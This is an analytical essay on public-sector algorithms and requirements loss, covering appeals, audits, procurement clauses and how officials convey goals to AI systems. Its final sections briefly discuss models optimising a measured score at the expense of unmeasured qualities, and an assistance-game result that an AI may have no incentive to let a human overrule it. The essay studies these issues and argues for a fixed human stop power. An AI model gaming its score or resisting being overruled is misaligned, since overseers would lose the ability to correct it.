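Agencies often answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person checks the result. Idaho used to let staff reconsider the budgets its tool set, and they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. Reviewers who could look at a person's circumstances therefore often disagreed with the software. The figure may overstate the share of all budgets that were too low, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

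The state then abolished that step. The remaining appeal process still included human review, but the review had lost most of its usefulness. One of two managers could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. A participant could go on to a hearing, but the hearing officer had no power to change the budget.

Reviewers may also base their opinions on the computer's output. In Houston, the district argued that a hearing officer was free to disregard a teacher's score. Smith wrote that this "beggars belief", given the board's own policies on low scores. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the scores, which would mean the ratings were not a fully independent check. The district denied having such a policy, and the court did not settle the dispute.

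A reviewer can correct a result when they have facts that the software lacked, time to consider them and the power to act. Review works less well when the software follows a wrong rule, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time may mistake the rule for official policy. Michigan's staff, for example, let many false fraud findings through. Ontario relies on doctors to correct their AI scribes' notes but does not require a sign-off.

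It is harder still when staff also have to do the work the system was supposed to do. Phoenix's "manual solutions" depended on pay advisers, and the new pay centre had 460 of them. Before the project, an adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. The department expected each to handle 200 after the move to the centre and 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015 it knew that each could manage only about 150, which gave the centre a capacity of 69,000 files. It still planned to give the centre 184,000, although it had removed some of the automation meant to make this possible.

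Even a small workaround can take a lot of labour. Suppose one missing function affects 3 per cent of those 184,000 files each month, and an adviser needs 20 minutes to fix each one by hand. That comes to 5,520 files and 1,840 hours a month, or the work of about 12 full-time advisers. Phoenix had more than 100 outstanding defects. When software fails to meet a requirement, a manual procedure can therefore meet it only if the agency has counted the hours and found the people. This is difficult in many projects because their savings come from employing fewer people.

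### Why appeals often find the error first

A person who appeals a decision compares it with their own life, while testers compare it with the specification and managers compare this month's totals with last month's. The person appealing can therefore notice a fact that nobody thought to put on the form, and they have a strong reason to pursue it. The lawyer in Arkansas found the home-care algorithm's errors by starting from his clients' cases. Complaints also start when the first wrong letters arrive, but an audit may take years.

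However, a low number of appeals doesn't prove a system is accurate. Hardly anyone complains about receiving too much, and the people most affected may be unable to complain. Almost 39 per cent of Idaho's participants had no legal guardian or conservator. A coordinator who worked with them testified that none of her clients could handle an appeal without help, and that most could not read the notice. Helpers had to gather medical reports and prepare witnesses, usually without pay.

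People who appeal also need to see how the agency reached its result. Idaho's assessors scored people in a booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at parts of the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher was concerned about its copyright. The court ordered the department to let them present the relevant pages. Seven years later the same problem arose with another assessment. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reports that the judge told the state to disclose the user's manual to people who requested it for an appeal, or find another vendor.

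An agency can correct individual decisions on appeal without fixing the rule that caused the errors. Australian officials did this when they cancelled individual Robodebts but kept averaging income to calculate others. Idaho's programme manager said that staff did look at complaints, but admitted it was not "a real good process". Although one successful appeal may be an accident, ten with the same cause suggest that the rule is wrong and that other people with the same problem have not appealed.

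### Checking a system already in use

An auditor can work through these steps without reading any code:

1. Ask for the acceptance record. It should name the official who accepted the system, the version, the date and the purpose. If there is no record, find out who allowed the launch.
2. Compare the functions in the approved project with those in use. For each missing one, ask who does the work now and how many hours it takes.
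3. Choose about 30 people from a source outside the system, such as an advice centre. Work out from the law what each should have received, then look up what they got. Thirty cases can reveal a fault but can't measure how common it is.
4. Sort the past year's successful appeals by cause. Where a cause recurs, check whether the agency changed the rule or only the individual results.
5. List everything that has changed since acceptance, including the law, the data, the people affected, the vendor's software and the use of the results. Each change needs a dated test or a written reason for not testing.
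6. Give reviewers a few cases with deliberate errors, clearly separated from real decisions. Record how many errors they find, and ask whether they would have had the power to correct them.

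## Keeping the goal intact across handoffs

Audits and appeals usually reveal that a goal was lost only after someone has gone without money or care. Preventing the loss is hard because a policy aim usually contains many requirements, and any of them can disappear at any handoff.

Suppose an aim contains 20 requirements and passes through four handoffs, from policy to mandate to tender to specification to code. Each requirement has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each handoff with its meaning intact.

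- Chance that a given requirement survives all four: 0.95⁴ = 0.815
- Average number that survive: 20 × 0.815 = 16.3
- Chance that all 20 survive: 0.95⁸⁰ = 0.017, or 1.7 per cent

People who get each requirement right 19 times out of 20 will therefore achieve the whole aim in about one project in 60. The agency could try to improve every handoff, or it could compare the finished system with the original aim and add what is missing.

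| What the agency does | Average number that survive | Chance that all 20 survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 16.3 | 1.7% |
| Halves the loss at every handoff | 18.1 | 13% |
| Adds a final check that recovers half of what was lost | 18.1 | 14% |
| Adds a final check that recovers 90% of what was lost | 19.6 | 69% |
| Halves the loss and adds the 90% check | 19.8 | 82% |

Even a mediocre final check does as well as halving the loss at every handoff, which would require several organisations to improve at once. Reaching 69 per cent through careful handoffs alone would require each one to lose only about one requirement in 214.

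### The Oakland calculation and its critics

The model adapts a famous calculation by two political scientists, Pressman and Wildavsky, in *Implementation* (1984; first published in 1973). They studied a federal project to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts the plan, in which the government would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company would lease the terminal, expand and hire. The money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character".

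By one count, the project needed 70 separate agreements. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being reached and they are independent, the chance of reaching all 70 is less than 3 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only about 50 per cent.

This seems to predict too much failure, since many federal programmes do work. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and argued that the model fits only one special case. People can also ask again after a refusal. If a request has an 80 per cent chance of approval each time, the chance of approval within two attempts is 96 per cent. Officials can bundle several agreements into one, or win over an influential agency whose support persuades the others.

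The same criticisms apply to the 20 requirements. The 95 per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes that each loss is independent of the others. If that assumption fails, the average of 16.3 still holds as long as each requirement keeps the same overall chance of survival, but the chance of keeping all 20 could be anywhere from zero to 81 per cent. It would be 81 per cent if each handoff either preserved everything or lost everything, perhaps because one careless team rewrote the whole document. If every project lost three or four requirements, all 20 would never survive.

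Some requirements are also more likely to be lost than others. Suppose 15 of the 20 are simple and never get lost, while five are awkward exceptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being lost at each handoff. The average loss at the first handoff is still 5 per cent. After four handoffs, about 17 requirements survive, which looks slightly better than before, but each exception has only a 41 per cent chance of surviving. The final check may also miss these exceptions. If it recovers 90 per cent of those lost, all 20 requirements survive 74 per cent of the time. If it recovers half, all 20 survive only 17 per cent of the time. An agency should therefore spend most of its checking time on exceptions and legal limits.

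### Why rewriting cannot restore a goal

The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, explains why the final check has to go back to the original aim. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

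Suppose a minister could have meant any of four equally likely rules about which household gets the heating grant: the home where the child sleeps, the one where the child is registered, the one where the legal guardian lives, or the one that receives child benefit. Identifying the intended rule takes two bits of information. The mandate narrows the choice to the first two rules, so it provides one bit.

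An analyst who has only the mandate can turn it into a flow chart or a template, but still can't tell which of the two rules the minister wanted. If the analyst picks a rule anyway, the new document will look more precise but contain no more information about the minister's intention.

In symbols, if somebody produces Z from Y without any other source of information about X, then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

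*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) gives a short proof. The information that Y and Z together hold about X can be split in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because Z came from Y alone. The term I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

The same reasoning covers a longer chain. If G is the goal and D₁ to D₄ are the documents, each written only from the one before, then:

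I(G;D₄) ≤ I(G;D₃) ≤ I(G;D₂) ≤ I(G;D₁)

*Quantum information theory* puts it bluntly: "once information has been lost, it is gone forever".

Under the inequality, a chain can lose nothing if every document is complete enough for a reader to reconstruct the relevant parts of the one before. Clear writing prevents later losses, but it can't restore what an earlier document left out. That requires another source, such as the statute, a conversation with the policy team or knowledge of how families live. For example, an analyst who once worked in a benefits office may notice that the contract doesn't mention foster families. Most agencies would therefore gain more from letting programmers talk directly to the policy team than from adopting a better template.

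### What studies of requirements work have measured

In 1994 the software researchers Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein published a study of traceability involving more than 100 practitioners. They distinguished a requirement's history before it enters a specification from its later path into code and tests. They found that most problems blamed on poor traceability came from missing information about the earlier stage. They also observed that the people who could record a requirement's origins often weren't the ones who would later need that information.

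The largest body of evidence comes from a survey called NaPiRE. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers collected from 228 companies in ten countries in 2014 and 2015. One person at each company chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21, then marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

| Problem | Companies that put it among their worst five | Share of those that blamed it for a project failure |
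|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 39% |
| Poor communication between project team and customer | 93 (41%) | 48% |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 51% |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 37% |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 33% |
| Insufficient support from the customer | 45 (20%) | 53% |

These answers give some support to the case for direct access. Companies that complained of poor communication with customers often named a lack of direct contact as a cause, and a respondent at a large company described sales teams and product managers acting as "proxies for the end user". Inconsistent requirements, which tidier documents could fix, ranked ninth with 19 per cent. However, weak access to customers' needs was listed separately and ranked only tenth.

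Missing traceability did not make the top ten. It may matter less than researchers think, or people may blame a missing requirement when the problem was the lack of a record that would have revealed the omission, because a lost reason is hard to notice.

Nearly a third of the survey's responses came from Brazil, and people who build software may be quick to blame their customers. The survey also measures opinions rather than counting how many requirements disappeared. *Req-Space* (2026) makes a similar point about such surveys, including a 2018 one by the Project Management Institute, a professional body, in which 35 per cent of respondents named inaccurate requirements gathering among the main causes of failed projects. That result is a good reason to worry about requirements, but it does not show that any particular kind of review would help.

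A smaller study, *Requirements are slipping through the gaps* (2011), looked at how communication gaps arise. Elizabeth Bjarnason, Krzysztof Wnuk and Björn Regnell interviewed nine practitioners at a large software company and attributed the gaps to the scale of the work, its timing, the lack of a common view and the way the company made decisions. The gaps led to wasted effort and products that disappointed customers. Interviews with nine people at one company can't establish how common this is, but timing and decision structures are also familiar problems in government.

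Research on AI requirements is newer. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) presents a tool that derives software requirements from two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, and explains each requirement in plain language. Its developers tested the explanations by showing five derived requirements to 25 engineers, who were not required to have legal expertise. Engineers are well placed to judge whether an explanation is clear, but a clear explanation can still misstate the law. An agency using such a tool would therefore also need a lawyer to compare each requirement with the original article.

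### Recording the reason

The cheapest way to protect a requirement is to attach a short note to it as soon as somebody writes it. For the heating grant, the note on the payment date might read:

- Requirement: families have the money by 1 December.
- Source: the minister's decision of 4 March.
- Reason: they need it before the first hard frost.
- Assumption: a payment takes up to 30 days to arrive.
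- Approved by: the head of family policy.

A team that finds this note ten years later will know that it can't move the payment run to January, but that it can move it to the end of November if payments become instant.

Reviewers can use the notes to check in both directions. If a requirement has no source, either somebody added it without authority or it rests on knowledge nobody wrote down. If part of the minister's aim has no matching requirement, somebody probably left that part out.

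At 15 minutes each, notes for 20 requirements take five hours to write. That is a small effort, but the official who writes them may get nothing in return, since they mainly help a programmer who arrives three years later. Someone with authority over both may therefore have to require the notes.

Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, reviewed the literature and questioned practitioners, and found that the benefits depend strongly on who uses the records, for what tasks and in what kind of project. An agency could therefore be selective, writing full notes for requirements that affect who gets what and skipping them for details such as the colour of a button.

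Notes fail when nobody updates them, because a reader who finds a few out of date will stop trusting the rest. Notes also offer little protection against someone who wants to mislead. In the Robodebt scheme, officials removed the written legal warning from the draft, so the record should be kept where its writers can add entries but not erase them.

### Drawing the goals

A goal model is a diagram that shows how the requirements work together, which a list of reasons may not do. The minister's aim goes at the top. The people drawing the diagram repeatedly ask what has to be true for each goal to succeed, until every branch ends in something that a particular person or machine can do. They then ask what could prevent each of those actions.

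For the heating grant, the possible obstacles include a child who has moved, a family that needs the money for rent, and a broken boiler. The broken boiler may surprise the minister, because cash for fuel doesn't help a family that can't run its heating. The minister can then decide whether to add a repair service or accept the gap, before a contract makes either choice expensive.

For a small grant, three or four people could probably draw a useful diagram in an afternoon. A large benefits system might need hundreds of boxes, and keeping them up to date would be a job in itself. It would be sensible to diagram only the parts where a mistake could deprive someone of help.

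The evidence for particular methods is thin. Méndez Fernández and colleagues complained that evidence in their field came mostly from isolated case studies and other small studies whose results are hard to generalise. The case for goal models therefore rests more on the logic of the K, S, R test, which requires people to state their assumptions, than on measured results. Goal models also work badly when ministers have deliberately kept the aim vague, because drawing the diagram means either repeating the vague phrase or having the argument the ministers were avoiding.

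### Test cases written by policy staff

The people who wrote the policy can also write down what the system should do in specific cases. They should do this before anyone writes the specification, so that its wording doesn't influence their answers. For example:

- A boy of three sleeps at his grandmother's home but is registered at his mother's. His grandmother has an income of £1,100 a month. She gets £200.
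- Two families share a house and a bank account. Both have a small child and a low income. Each gets £200.
- A girl turns five on 30 November. The policy team can't agree on the answer, so it asks the minister.

The third case is useful before a single line of code exists. It reveals a decision that a programmer would otherwise make alone.

The agency can give the vendor half of the cases at the start, as examples of what the policy means, and keep the rest secret until acceptance so that the vendor can't build to them. At each handoff, someone can also work through the cases by hand using only the new document. If the grandmother got her money under the mandate but not under the contract, the staff have found the change before paying anyone to build the system.

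Two people might each spend half an hour on each case, so 50 cases would take 50 hours of work. If a fault affects 2 per cent of households, 50 cases picked at random have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one that exposes it, and it takes about 150 cases to reach 95 per cent. Staff can do much better than random selection by writing a case for every exception in the law and every assumption about the data.

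A system that learns from data may get one case right and a slightly different one wrong, so a single right answer proves little. Staff can write small variations on each case and set the share that the system must get right. They can also specify pairs of cases that should get the same result, such as two families who differ only in their surname.

No controlled trial shows how much such cases reduce the loss of goals in government projects. The best support is indirect and comes from Arkansas, where individual clients' cases exposed the errors in the state's home-care algorithm. Cases written in advance apply the same method before anyone's care is cut. They also come closest to the final check in the opening calculation, because their correct answers come directly from the intended goal, not from any of the documents in between.

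However, policy staff won't write test cases for situations they don't know about, such as a family that shares a bank account. Caseworkers and advice charities can suggest some of the missing cases. Policy staff must also update the expected answers when the law changes, or the tests will enforce the old policy.

### Policy and technical staff on one team

When policy officials and programmers work on the same team, they can replace some handoffs with conversation. A programmer can ask what "lives with" means and get an answer from a policy official the same morning. Colorado is trying this with the Colorado Benefits Management System, which once contained more than nine hundred incorrect rules. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes how the state decided to do this.

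The vendor's contract was due to end in June 2027. A federal law passed in 2025 had also changed the rules for food stamps and Medicaid. Updating the old software to match would cost about $60 million, and on the vendor's normal timetable the update might miss the federal deadlines. A county worker could have to go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application.

The state had planned to spend $10 million on 29 project managers who would write documents for the next tender. In December 2024 it hired its first head of product, a manager responsible for what the system should do and for whom. She proposed spending $4.5 million on 14 technologists instead, including engineers and people who study how staff and families use the system. The saving came from hiring fewer people at a similar cost per person, about $321,000 compared with $345,000 under the original plan. The state also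 gained staff who could question the vendor's technical claims.

She also commissioned independent assessments of the software. These showed that its parts were far more entangled than the state had been led to believe, so even small changes were risky and expensive. A complete rebuild turned out to be safer than repair and to cost about as much. The early estimate is $140 million to $190 million over three to four years.

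The Colorado case shows that in-house experts can discover a costly fact that managing a vendor had not revealed. The head of product reported directly to the heads of both main departments, so she could get a decision without going through several layers of approval. Early tests suggest the new design could reduce errors by 25 per cent, but the system is not finished. The account also relies on interviews and correspondence with senior state officials, who had reasons to present their decision favourably.

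A mixed team without such authority may only hear about problems sooner. The team also takes time from people who have little to spare. In the NaPiRE survey, respondents from small companies that worked in short cycles complained that customers skipped meetings or had no time to explain their needs. Policy officials preparing a budget might well do the same.

Technical staff can also influence the policy too much. In Citron's account, Massachusetts specialists steered officials away from rules that were hard to automate. A mixed team could make this worse, since the programmer is present when officials discuss the options. The team should record any policy change made for technical reasons and send it to someone with authority over the policy.

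Many agencies will never build their own AI systems. Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* finds that public bodies currently focus on buying off-the-shelf licences for office tools. It recommends that procurement officers learn the basics of AI and that project and technology teams learn how procurement works. With a finished product, the two groups can help most by examining its settings together and trying it on their own cases before signing.

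### Buying in stages

An agency can avoid committing the whole budget to its first interpretation of the goal. Much as Project Maven's managers did, it might pay two vendors to each build a small working version, test both versions on the policy staff's cases, and offer the better vendor a larger contract. Each further stage then depends on a test the agency described in advance.

A stage costs money and time, so it has to prevent enough bad purchases to be worthwhile. Suppose a system costs £10 million and has a 30 per cent chance of being useless for the policy. A £600,000 trial would catch three out of four useless systems. On average it saves:

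0.30 × 0.75 × £10 million = £2.25 million

That is well above the cost of the trial. But if the chance of failure is only 5 per cent, the average saving falls to £375,000 and the trial is a waste of money. Stages therefore suit a new use of AI better than a payroll package that a hundred similar agencies already run. The calculation changes if failure could harm the public, since the losses from a bad benefits system may far exceed its purchase price.

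Amsterdam dropped its welfare fraud model after a disappointing pilot, whereas Canada's Phoenix executives cancelled the pilot and launched anyway. The outcomes differed partly because of who could act on bad news. A stage protects the goal only if someone other than the project's managers sees the results and can end the contract. The agency also needs a way to continue the service without the new system, because it can hardly refuse that system once it has dismissed its old staff.

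### Clauses that a buyer can test

Governments often promise that a human will oversee an AI system, but contracts may let the vendor decide what form that oversight takes. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning each principle of this kind into a requirement for how people and the system interact, and then writing that requirement into contract clauses. A clause can be a mandatory condition, a criterion for scoring bids or a condition of acceptance. The clauses cover five areas: explanations, human control, users' training and workload, records of who decided what, and changes in the system's behaviour over time.

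For the heating agency, the principle of human oversight might develop like this:

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | Officials are responsible for every refusal. |
| Interaction requirement | A caseworker can recognise and reverse a wrong refusal. |
| Mandatory condition | Any caseworker can override a recommendation without a supervisor's approval. The system logs the recommendation and the final decision. |
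| Scoring criterion | Bids earn points for how quickly and accurately caseworkers correct errors in a demonstration. |
| Acceptance condition | Ten caseworkers handle 40 test cases each at their normal speed. Eight of each 40 contain a wrong refusal, and together the caseworkers correct at least 90 per cent of these. |

The mandatory condition follows an example from Abbasi and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. The last row is the most useful because a vendor could satisfy the mandatory condition with an override hidden behind four menus. Abbasi and colleagues warn about controls that exist but are unusable because of poor screen design or time pressure. If caseworkers at their normal speed correct only 30 of the 80 wrong refusals, the agency knows that it is not providing the oversight it promised.

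At six minutes a case, this test takes 40 hours of caseworkers' time, plus the work of preparing the cases. The agency can also compare the caseworkers' results with and without the software to see whether the recommendations make them overlook errors they would otherwise catch. If the caseworkers do badly either way, the problem may be their training or workload, which the vendor can't fix alone.

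The proposal is conceptual, and Abbasi and colleagues leave practical trials to later work. A buyer with little leverage may not get the clauses into a standard licence, but it can still run the acceptance test during a free trial and reject a product that fails. The clauses also need to cover updates, because a new version of the model or its screen can cause a product that passed the test to fail it. The contract could require the vendor to announce such changes and let the agency repeat the test before they take effect.

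### Leaving requirements open

All of these practices assume that the original goal should stay largely unchanged. Many software developers would dispute that. They argue that people discover what they need by using an early version, and that a long list of requirements written beforehand only records guesses. On this view, the agency should release something small, watch what happens and revise the requirements every few weeks.

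The opening arithmetic assumes that the 20 requirements are correct from the start, but a minister may ask for an online form and learn within a week that the poorest families don't have internet access. Holding the vendor to the form would then preserve the minister's wording at the expense of the goal. Repeated contact with users also brings new information into the chain, and the data processing inequality shows that what earlier documents lost can't be recovered without it. If three rounds of checking each recovered half of what was still missing, and the repairs caused no new losses, the chance of keeping all 20 requirements would rise from 1.7 to 63 per cent.

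Survey evidence suggests that short cycles do not solve the problem by themselves. Méndez Fernández and colleagues compared companies that used agile methods, which deliver software in short cycles, with plan-driven companies, which planned most of the work in advance. Among large companies, 44 per cent of the agile ones and 47 per cent of the plan-driven ones put incomplete or hidden requirements among their worst problems. Changing goals troubled 44 per cent of the large agile companies and 27 per cent of the large plan-driven ones. These results make it hard to believe that agile methods prevent goals from drifting, but they don't show that agile methods cause the drift, because the groups contained only 39 and 30 companies and the agile companies may have taken on less predictable projects.

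Experiments in government also affect people who can't choose another supplier. If a benefits agency tests a wrong income rule on a thousand families, some may not be able to pay the rent, whereas a shop that tests a confusing page might lose a few sales. An agency also can't treat a legal entitlement as a guess to revise later, because only the legislature can change it.

The agency can combine the two approaches by separating ends from means. For the heating grant, it could fix who is entitled to the money, the amount, the date and the right to correct an address. It could leave open the layout of the form, the source of the income data and the way families prove where a child lives. The vendor's team can then experiment with the open items, while any change to the fixed ones goes to the official who approved them. If a fixed requirement proves wrong in practice, the official should hear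 about it quickly and be able to change it lawfully.

Requirements can still be lost at every release. If there is a release every two weeks and each requirement has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving each one, an average of 2.4 of the 20 requirements would be lost within a year. Rerunning the policy staff's test cases before every release would catch many of these losses, with little extra work once the cases exist.

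## Setting objectives for AI when the principal cannot write them technically

An official can now give a language model instructions in plain English, with no analyst or programmer in between. This removes some handoffs, but the official still has to know what to ask for and whether the system delivered it. The minister behind the heating grant could have trouble in three ways:

- She can't state the aim fully. She wants small children to be warm, but has never thought about a child whose registered address isn't where he sleeps.
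- She can't state it technically. She knows that missing a cold home is far worse than a wasted visit, but couldn't turn that into a threshold of 0.1.
- She can't judge whether the result serves the aim. She reads that 97 per cent of payments arrived on time, and can't tell from this how many children the system missed.

A principal may have an incomplete aim, be unable to translate it into technical terms, or be unable to judge the result. Questions and examples can bring out the missing parts of an aim, and a programmer or a language model can translate it. Judging the result takes facts from outside the system, which for a home-care algorithm could come from visiting the homes. Being unable to judge the result is the most dangerous of the three problems, because a principal who recognises a bad result can correct an incomplete or badly translated aim by trial and error. The Arkansas officials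 who missed the errors in their home-care algorithm had no reason to ask for a correction.

### Why every objective has gaps

In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's objective to a contract. Their argument has three premises:

1. No contract covers every case. People can't foresee everything, and writing down even the cases they do foresee would take too long. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this to language models, where a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible answer to every possible input.
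2. People manage with incomplete contracts because norms and courts fill the gaps. A decorator who agrees to paint a kitchen will cover the floor, although the contract doesn't mention it. If he ruins the floor, a court will probably treat reasonable care as part of the deal.
3. A system that only maximises a written reward has nothing to fill the gaps. If the reward counts painted wall and speed, paint on the floor costs the system nothing.

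"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that an AI system needs some counterpart to the norms and courts that fill gaps in human contracts. It proposes research into how people connect a contract with these institutions, so that AI can do the same.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since a policy that depends on only ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible cases. The second is true of societies with good institutions, but those institutions can be slow, as the four years of Robodebt showed. Norms also can't settle a question on which coalition members disagreed from the start.

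The third premise is now the most outdated. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them on a reward, so they have some idea of how decorators treat floors. This knowledge gives them a partial counterpart to norms, but they have no counterpart to courts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legal systems limit the damage from vague rules through precedent, appeals and amendments, and that training a model on written principles has no comparable safeguards.

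### Paying for the part that can be measured

A gap in a contract does more harm when the contract also pays a bonus for something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her attention among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. If effort is equally burdensome to her on every task, a larger bonus for one task leads her to give the others less attention.

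"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper's model supports that fear. It shows that the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus for the measured task should be, and that sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

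Suppose a caseworker has eight hours, and the value of her day is the hours she spends deciding claims multiplied by the hours she spends checking them. If she spends four hours on each, the value is 4 × 4 = 16. If the agency pays her a bonus for each decision, and this leads her to spend seven hours deciding and one checking, the value falls to 7 × 1 = 7, less than half of what it was.

Training moves a model towards whatever scores well, so the result is similar to paying a worker a bonus for measured work, even though a model doesn't get tired or draw a wage. Qualities the score doesn't measure survive only if they happen to correlate with it. A fixed wage works because most people will do a reasonable job without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a model is to train it less hard on the measured score, or to penalise it for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

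Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The heating agency could let software calculate payments, which staff can check exactly, and leave claims of hardship to caseworkers whose pay doesn't depend on speed.

### Systems that are unsure of the goal

Another approach is to build a system that does not treat its instructions as the whole goal. In an assistance game, a mathematical model of this idea, a human and an AI assistant share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets out the usual form. The assistant begins with a probability for each possible goal, watches what the human does and updates the probabilities. Asking the human a question is useful if the answer would change what the assistant does next.

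Suppose an assistant finds two possible readings of an instruction and assigns one a probability of 80 per cent. Acting on the right reading gains 10 points and acting on the wrong one loses 40. Asking the human which is right loses 2 points for the time it takes them to answer.

- Act on the likelier reading: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0
- Ask first and get the right answer: 10 − 2 = 8

So the assistant should ask. It would have to be more than 96 per cent sure before acting at once became the better choice.

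*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with the common method of training language models on human ratings. Raters usually score one answer at a time, which discourages a model from asking a question or admitting doubt. The paper also shows that a computer can solve a fairly complex assistance game, in which an assistant helps someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan. One difficulty is that the assistant needs a good model of how people respond to it.

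The calculation above also assumes that the human answers correctly. Suppose instead that the answer is right with probability q and the assistant always follows it. Asking is then worth:

10q − 40(1 − q) − 2 = 50q − 42

Asking the principal and following her answer gains 3 points on average if she is right 90 per cent of the time, and nothing if she is right 84 per cent of the time. If she doesn't understand the question and picks an answer at random, it loses 17 points on average. An assistant that recognised a random answer could ignore it, but would still lose 2 points by asking.

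A minister can't say whether the program should match records by claimant number or by property number, but she can settle the issue by saying who should get the money when a boy sleeps at his grandmother's home. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes this tension in software projects, where users can easily answer a vague question but their answer gives little guidance, and they may be unable to answer a technical one.

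Recent agents rarely ask users about requirements they have left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On information tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5 per cent of runs (23.0 and 11.8 per cent). All the models together asked 609 questions, of which 24 per cent were about something the user had omitted and 53 per cent were about something the user had already said.

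The answers could also mislead the agent. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. Runs in which an answer conflicted with the task scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other runs in which the agent asked a question.

Some tests avoid this problem by design. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent questions a simulated client who has the complete requirements, and a supervisor checks every reply before the agent sees it. This is a good way to measure how well an agent asks questions, but a real minister doesn't have complete requirements or a supervisor to check the replies.

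Assistance games offer less protection when the system knows more than the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an assistant has no incentive to let a human overrule it if it knows everything the human knows. This is reasonable within the model because the human's decision adds no information. But a minister who can't judge the results is in the same position as that human, and the assistant may be wrong about her goal. Her power to stop the system should therefore come from a fixed rule, not from the system's calculation of whether stopping would help.

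### Cases, comparisons and principles

A principal who can't write an objective can still convey a goal in other ways.

| Method | Example for the heating grant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge concrete cases | "The grandmother should get the £200." | Fifty cases leave most combinations of facts untested. |
| Compare two outputs | "This refusal letter is kinder than that one." | Both letters may rest on the wrong address. |
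| Write principles | "The money follows the child." | People may disagree about a child who spends half the week in each home. |

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes a study in which people without technical training built filters for online content they didn't want to see. They found labeling examples natural, whereas writing rules or prompts forced them to turn their intuitions into general patterns. Some found this useful for working out what they wanted, and others found it exhausting. Keyword rules were especially laborious because a person might have to list a thousand words where a language model could infer the pattern from ten.

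People can convey a quality they recognise but can't define, such as a kind tone, by comparing outputs. This works poorly for a legal limit, because someone reading two letters can't see which one applies the right rule.

An interview can raise questions the principal has never considered, which none of these methods does. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model interview people about what they wanted when validating email addresses, recommending content and making moral judgements. People said this took less effort than writing prompts or labelling examples, and that it raised considerations they had not anticipated.

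The heating agency could sensibly start with an interview to find the gaps, then write a short list of principles, and then add cases that specify what each principle means. It would still need to check the results in people's homes. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that many people using Operator, an agent that controls a computer, did not notice its errors, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent did the job.

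### When developers write the principles

AI companies now write principles on a large scale in behaviour specifications, which describe how a developer wants its models to act. A purchasing term such as the GSA's accuracy clause may end up in one of these documents. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in model specs. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflicted. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote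 the scales that the researchers used to score how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models' answers differed substantially on over 70,000 of the requests.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using three models as judges. The judges faulted all five models in 0.7 per cent of cases where the answers were alike, and in 9.7 per cent of cases where they differed most. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may not permit any answer. For example, the instruction to assume the user's best intentions clashed with safety rules when a risky question could have come from a genuine researcher.

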